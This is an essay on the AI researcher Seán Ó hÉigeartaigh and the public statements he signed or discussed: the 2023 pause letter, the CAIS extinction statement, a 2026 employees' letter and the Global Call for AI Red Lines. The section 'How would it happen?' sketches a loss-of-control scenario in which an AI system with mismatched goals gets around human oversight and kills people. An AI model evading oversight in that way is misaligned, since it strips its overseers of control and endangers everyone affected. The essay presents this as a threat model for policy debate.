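Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lays out much of the evidence for this. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Opponents of a Californian AI safety bill in 2024 warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", although the bill was about testing models before release. The article's author is writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh and based much of the article on that paper, so it is not an independent check on his view.

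The evidence weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. More importantly, a country that isn't racing can still overtake one that has paused. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues mainly about what China is trying to do, but the objection depends only on what Chinese companies could do during a long pause. His case therefore supports a short pause among the leading American companies, which on his account make up most of the race. A pause of several years would probably need China's agreement. He thinks the race story makes such agreement harder to reach, and calls the story "dangerous" partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

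The letter describes an "out-of-control race" between "AI labs" and does not mention China. One of its prominent signatories, Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. So Ó hÉigeartaigh could sign the letter in 2023 and call the race with China a fiction two years later without contradicting himself. The letter is still in some tension with the 2018 paper, since telling companies that they are in a race may encourage them to go faster. FLI would presumably reply that it can't ask people to stop racing without mentioning the race.

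### What happened after the letter

No company paused. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop them and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

Governments did more. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government and called for rigorous standards for evaluating systems. Britain held the first global summit on AI safety, where 28 countries promised to cooperate. The European Parliament passed the AI Act, which Aguirre considered perhaps the most significant step. These steps cover part of the letter's proposals on oversight and testing. There had been little progress on liability, and Aguirre was still asking for independent audits, public money for safety research and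 regulators with real powers.

It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. It had a small direct effect when UNESCO used it to press governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. But the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021. Some of the progress also did not last, as President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### The 2026 letter from inside the companies

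In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies renewed the call to slow down. The text that Mowshowitz reproduces had 1,224 signatures. The signatories wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work.

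The later letter called for making a slowdown possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This was a smaller request than FLI's in 2023, but it addressed a flaw in the earlier letter, which demanded a verifiable pause when nobody had the means to verify one. It was also much easier to sign, because people who disagree about whether AI development should slow down now can still agree that it should be possible.

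FLI's selection of prominent signatories in 2023 included three researchers from DeepMind and nobody then working at OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2026 the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the text. By one count, which used LinkedIn figures for the size of the workforce, only 9.8% of staff at Anthropic signed, along with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind together.

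Amodei's signature is striking because he had favoured an "entente strategy" in a 2024 essay. Transformer describes this as a plan for allied countries to scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to advanced chips. He may still believe in it, since a country can try to stay ahead and also want the option of an agreed slowdown. But trying to stay ahead gives rivals little reason to trust an offer to slow down together.

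Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the 2023 letter, complained that the employees were "softpedaling". They had written that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", which he thought was too weak a description of a serious chance of destroying civilisation. Other critics saw even preparing for a slowdown as a step towards international tyranny. Mowshowitz defended the vague wording as necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

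Ó hÉigeartaigh does not appear to have commented publicly on the employees' letter. Its signatories mainly fear that competition will push companies and countries to move faster than is safe, a concern close to the one he and Cave set out in 2018.

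## The 2023 statement on extinction risk and later calls for limits

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by then. Ó hÉigeartaigh is also on the published list of signatories.

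In a preamble on its page, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says that people found it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it hoped a succinct statement would open up discussion. CAIS also wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that people know others share their belief. A researcher who worries about extinction but expects colleagues to laugh will keep quiet. A list of signatories headed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, makes it easier to speak up. A short statement also attracts more signatures, since every extra sentence gives somebody a reason not to sign.

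The statement was only 22 words long, but it could still be misunderstood. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed it, soon explained on his blog that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had paid little attention to the word "extinction".

### What a signatory agrees to

The sentence combines three claims: AI could cause human extinction, people can reduce that risk, and reducing it deserves priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

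Strictly, the claim that AI could cause extinction is true if the probability is above zero. Signatories presumably think the probability is high enough to matter, but the statement contains no figure. Many AI researchers would agree with the claim. In a 2024 survey of 2,778 of them by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad, depending on the wording of the question.

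The claim that people can reduce the risk got less attention, though it isn't trivial. Someone could believe both that AI may kill everyone and that competition between companies makes any remedy hopeless.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's later work helps to show why the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is odd. *Extinction of the Human Species* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the research on what could kill everyone. He concludes that a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, although he cites one estimate that a war between Russia and the United States would kill over five billion people. He also thinks a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of extinction. The comparison therefore works best as a claim about how seriously governments should take AI, though a government that neglects pandemics could meet that standard while doing little about AI.

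The statement specifies no cause of extinction and proposes no policy, which made it easy for the heads of AI companies to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, though none of them had backed the pause. Signing did not commit them to stop training larger models. Some readers suspected that the companies wanted regulation that would burden smaller rivals. That motive might explain why the chief executives signed, but it hardly explains why many professors did.

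### How would it happen?

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, objected that the statement never explains how AI would cause extinction. Without a scenario, outsiders can't judge whether the fear is reasonable, and governments can't tell which measures would help.

The 2023 statement doesn't set out specific scenarios, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review describes three, taken from earlier work by Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, and two colleagues. In the first, people might use AI to fight far more destructive wars, or AI might help a conflict to escalate. In the second, AI might speed up sciences such as biology faster than anyone can understand or govern the results. In the third, which the review links most directly to extinction, people might lose control of artificial general intelligence.

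In a rough scenario for loss of control, developers build a system that can act on its own and plan better than any human, but its goals don't fully match theirs. Human oversight would interfere with those goals, so the system finds a way around it. It then pursues them, perhaps by altering the Earth's environment on a huge scale, and people die because its plans don't account for their survival.

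This account is more detailed than the statement, but it still does not explain how the system would get the physical means to alter the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that many research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely. He also stresses that extinction from any cause would require events that are historically very rare or "entirely unprecedented", so it may be unreasonable to expect a detailed and well-tested scenario.

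Cristianini's objection is strongest when the statement is treated as a guide to policy. A treaty on military AI would do little about a system that escapes its developers' control, and a government that had read only the statement would not know which problem to work on. The objection is weaker as a reason not to sign, because people can agree that AI poses a risk of extinction while disagreeing about how it would happen.

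### The worry about crying wolf

Ó hÉigeartaigh does not appear to have explained publicly why he signed. His most relevant remarks are on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, where he posts as Sean_o_h. In 2023 he wrote there that he worried the campaign to raise awareness of AI risk had succeeded too soon.

He thought that AI capable of threatening humanity was most likely more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 the public would have seen AI's benefits and its everyday harms but no catastrophe, and the politicians who had spoken up in 2023 would look silly. People would then stop listening just as the danger became acute. He didn't conclude that the campaign was wrong, but he wanted campaigners to admit that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and not to assume that most AI researchers now agreed with them. He also saw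 that the senior names on such statements were making it easier for worried researchers to speak, as CAIS had hoped.

A commenter replied that AI would keep doing impressive things whatever happened, so few people would come to see the 2023 warnings as a false alarm. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this "plausible-to-likely" and "a strong counter-argument". The commenter has been right so far, as AI has advanced so quickly that the warnings look, if anything, less premature now than they did in 2023.

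Ó hÉigeartaigh had also conceded that hedging about dates might weaken the message if dangerous AI came soon. He still thought his advice was worth following because very short timelines were "far from consensus" even on the forum. That was a reasonable judgment in 2023, but hedging now looks more harmful than he expected.

### Present harms against future ones

Another objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. The statement mentions no present harms, but in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks wanted governments to face extinction risk while they "grapple with immediate AI risks".

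Critics made this objection more forcefully about Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Computer Weekly reported that more than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations called the summit a "missed opportunity" for putting speculative risks above real ones. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute complained that the organisers had in effect ignored years of research on AI ethics. Mittelstadt asked why governments were so reluctant to regulate when researchers knew the present risks and had ways to deal with them.

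Ó hÉigeartaigh had addressed this dispute four years before the statement. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) describe one community of researchers that studies immediate problems, such as privacy and biased algorithms, and another that studies less certain ones, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They argue that it is a mistake to see these problems as disconnected, and that each community has good reasons to take an interest in the other's work.

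On the forum in 2023, he gave examples of proposals that both sides could support, including outside evaluation of AI systems, licensing, legal liability and oversight of powerful technology companies. An outside auditor can check a model for both racial bias and the ability to design pathogens.

This answers only part of the objection. The two sets of concerns can be compatible in theory and still compete for ministers' time. Shared policies help only if governments adopt them, and Mittelstadt complained that governments talked about the future instead of regulating the present.

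Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to have taken this seriously. In The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*, he welcomed the governments' agreement on catastrophic risk but added that it "must not detract from the crucial work of addressing these concrete harms", such as bias and loss of privacy. He had also urged people on the forum not to antagonise AI ethics researchers, partly because those researchers were quite likely to look right in five years.

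### What he wanted from governments

The CAIS statement contains no policy proposals, but Ó hÉigeartaigh made some a week after the summit. *The AI Summit was a promising start* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argued that the governments' agreement there was only a first step.

Ó hÉigeartaigh based his case for binding rules on a review of AI companies' voluntary safety practices. Just before the summit, the British government published a 42-point outline of good safety practice, and he was part of a team that checked the six biggest AI companies against it. None met all the standards, and none had prepared responses to worst-case scenarios or let outsiders scrutinise its training data. Meta and Amazon got lower grades than the rest. He concluded that "we cannot rely on voluntary self-regulation".

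He wanted national regulators with the expertise and power to intervene at every stage of an AI system's development, "as with new medicines", and not just to approve the finished product. That is close to the pause letter's idea that developers should have to show their systems are safe, but the article does not call for a halt to training. He described GPT-4 as "perhaps not overly concerning" but worried about the size of the jump from its predecessor and what another few jumps like it might bring, which is consistent with his signing the pause letter.

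National rules would not be enough, because chips, data and users cross borders. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted the next two summits, in South Korea and France, to work out which standards had to be international and which each country could set. He thought China had to be included, and described its rules on generative AI as some of "the most robust in the world". He also wanted poorer countries, most of which had been absent, to take part, so that the world would not split into "a club of wealthy countries doing AI" and everyone else. He repeated in the article on the University of Cambridge's website that extreme risks must not distract from bias, hate speech and misinformation.

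It was a fairly full programme for an opinion piece, but it did not identify anything that AI companies should never be allowed to build or do.

### The call for red lines

In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for outright prohibitions. He is listed among its "Initial Signatories", as are his CSER colleagues Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at a United Nations meeting that September, according to its press release (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025).

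The text urges governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line is a use or behaviour of AI so dangerous that nobody may permit it under any circumstances. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, two nonprofits called the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, give examples. Governments might ban:

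- giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons
- deploying AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction
- developing AI that people can't immediately shut down if they lose control of it
- developing AI that can copy or significantly improve itself "without explicit human authorization"

The organisers endorse none of these and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Ó hÉigeartaigh's signature therefore shows that he wants enforceable international bans, but not which ones. The wording will matter a great deal. The last example might not restrain a company that deliberately uses AI to speed up its AI research, because the company has authorised that use.

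For enforcement, the organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They point out that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The precedent shows that rivals can agree to inspections, but AI would be harder to inspect than chemical weapons. As Ó hÉigeartaigh noted in his article on the summit, a new AI system may have abilities that even its developer discovers only months after release.

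Unlike the CAIS statement, the call does not have the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its prominent signatories, though OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. The list of organisations includes the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, but none of those three companies. A company gives up little by signing a call, but Z.ai's signature gives some support to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that Chinese developers can be partners in setting limits.

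Governments do not appear to have met the request, with less than a month of 2026 left. The organisers had always aimed for less than the call demanded. By the end of the year they hoped for a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing countries to start them, neither of which would be an agreement in force. In the first six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries, where participants repeatedly identified the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and mass manipulation.

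### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a stricter text, the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* does not name Ó hÉigeartaigh among the front-page signatories, and he has made no known public remark supporting the statement. Because it has more than 134,000 signatures, his absence from the front page is only weak evidence that he did not sign. He also has no known connection to the institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026.

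### His remarks since 2025

Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed his review of extinction risks on the London Futurists podcast in April 2025. An Irish Times podcast from September 2026, *AI could kill us all say whistleblowers*, has the keyword "cambridge-university", but its description names no guest, so it can't serve as evidence of his views.

In a 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ó hÉigeartaigh, posting as Sean_o_h, listed his public criticisms of Anthropic. One was that the company had retreated from commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The Red Lines organisers cite that policy as an early example of red lines in practice. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, this is a good argument for putting such limits in a treaty, which the company could not loosen on its own.

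He has also complained on the forum about how few people do the dull work of turning principles into rules. Large companies pay staff to sit on the committees that write technical standards, while academics and campaigners on the other side fit it in around teaching and fundraising. He added that the European Union's AI Office, which he considers one of the most important bodies for implementing safety rules, was still struggling to fill its posts.
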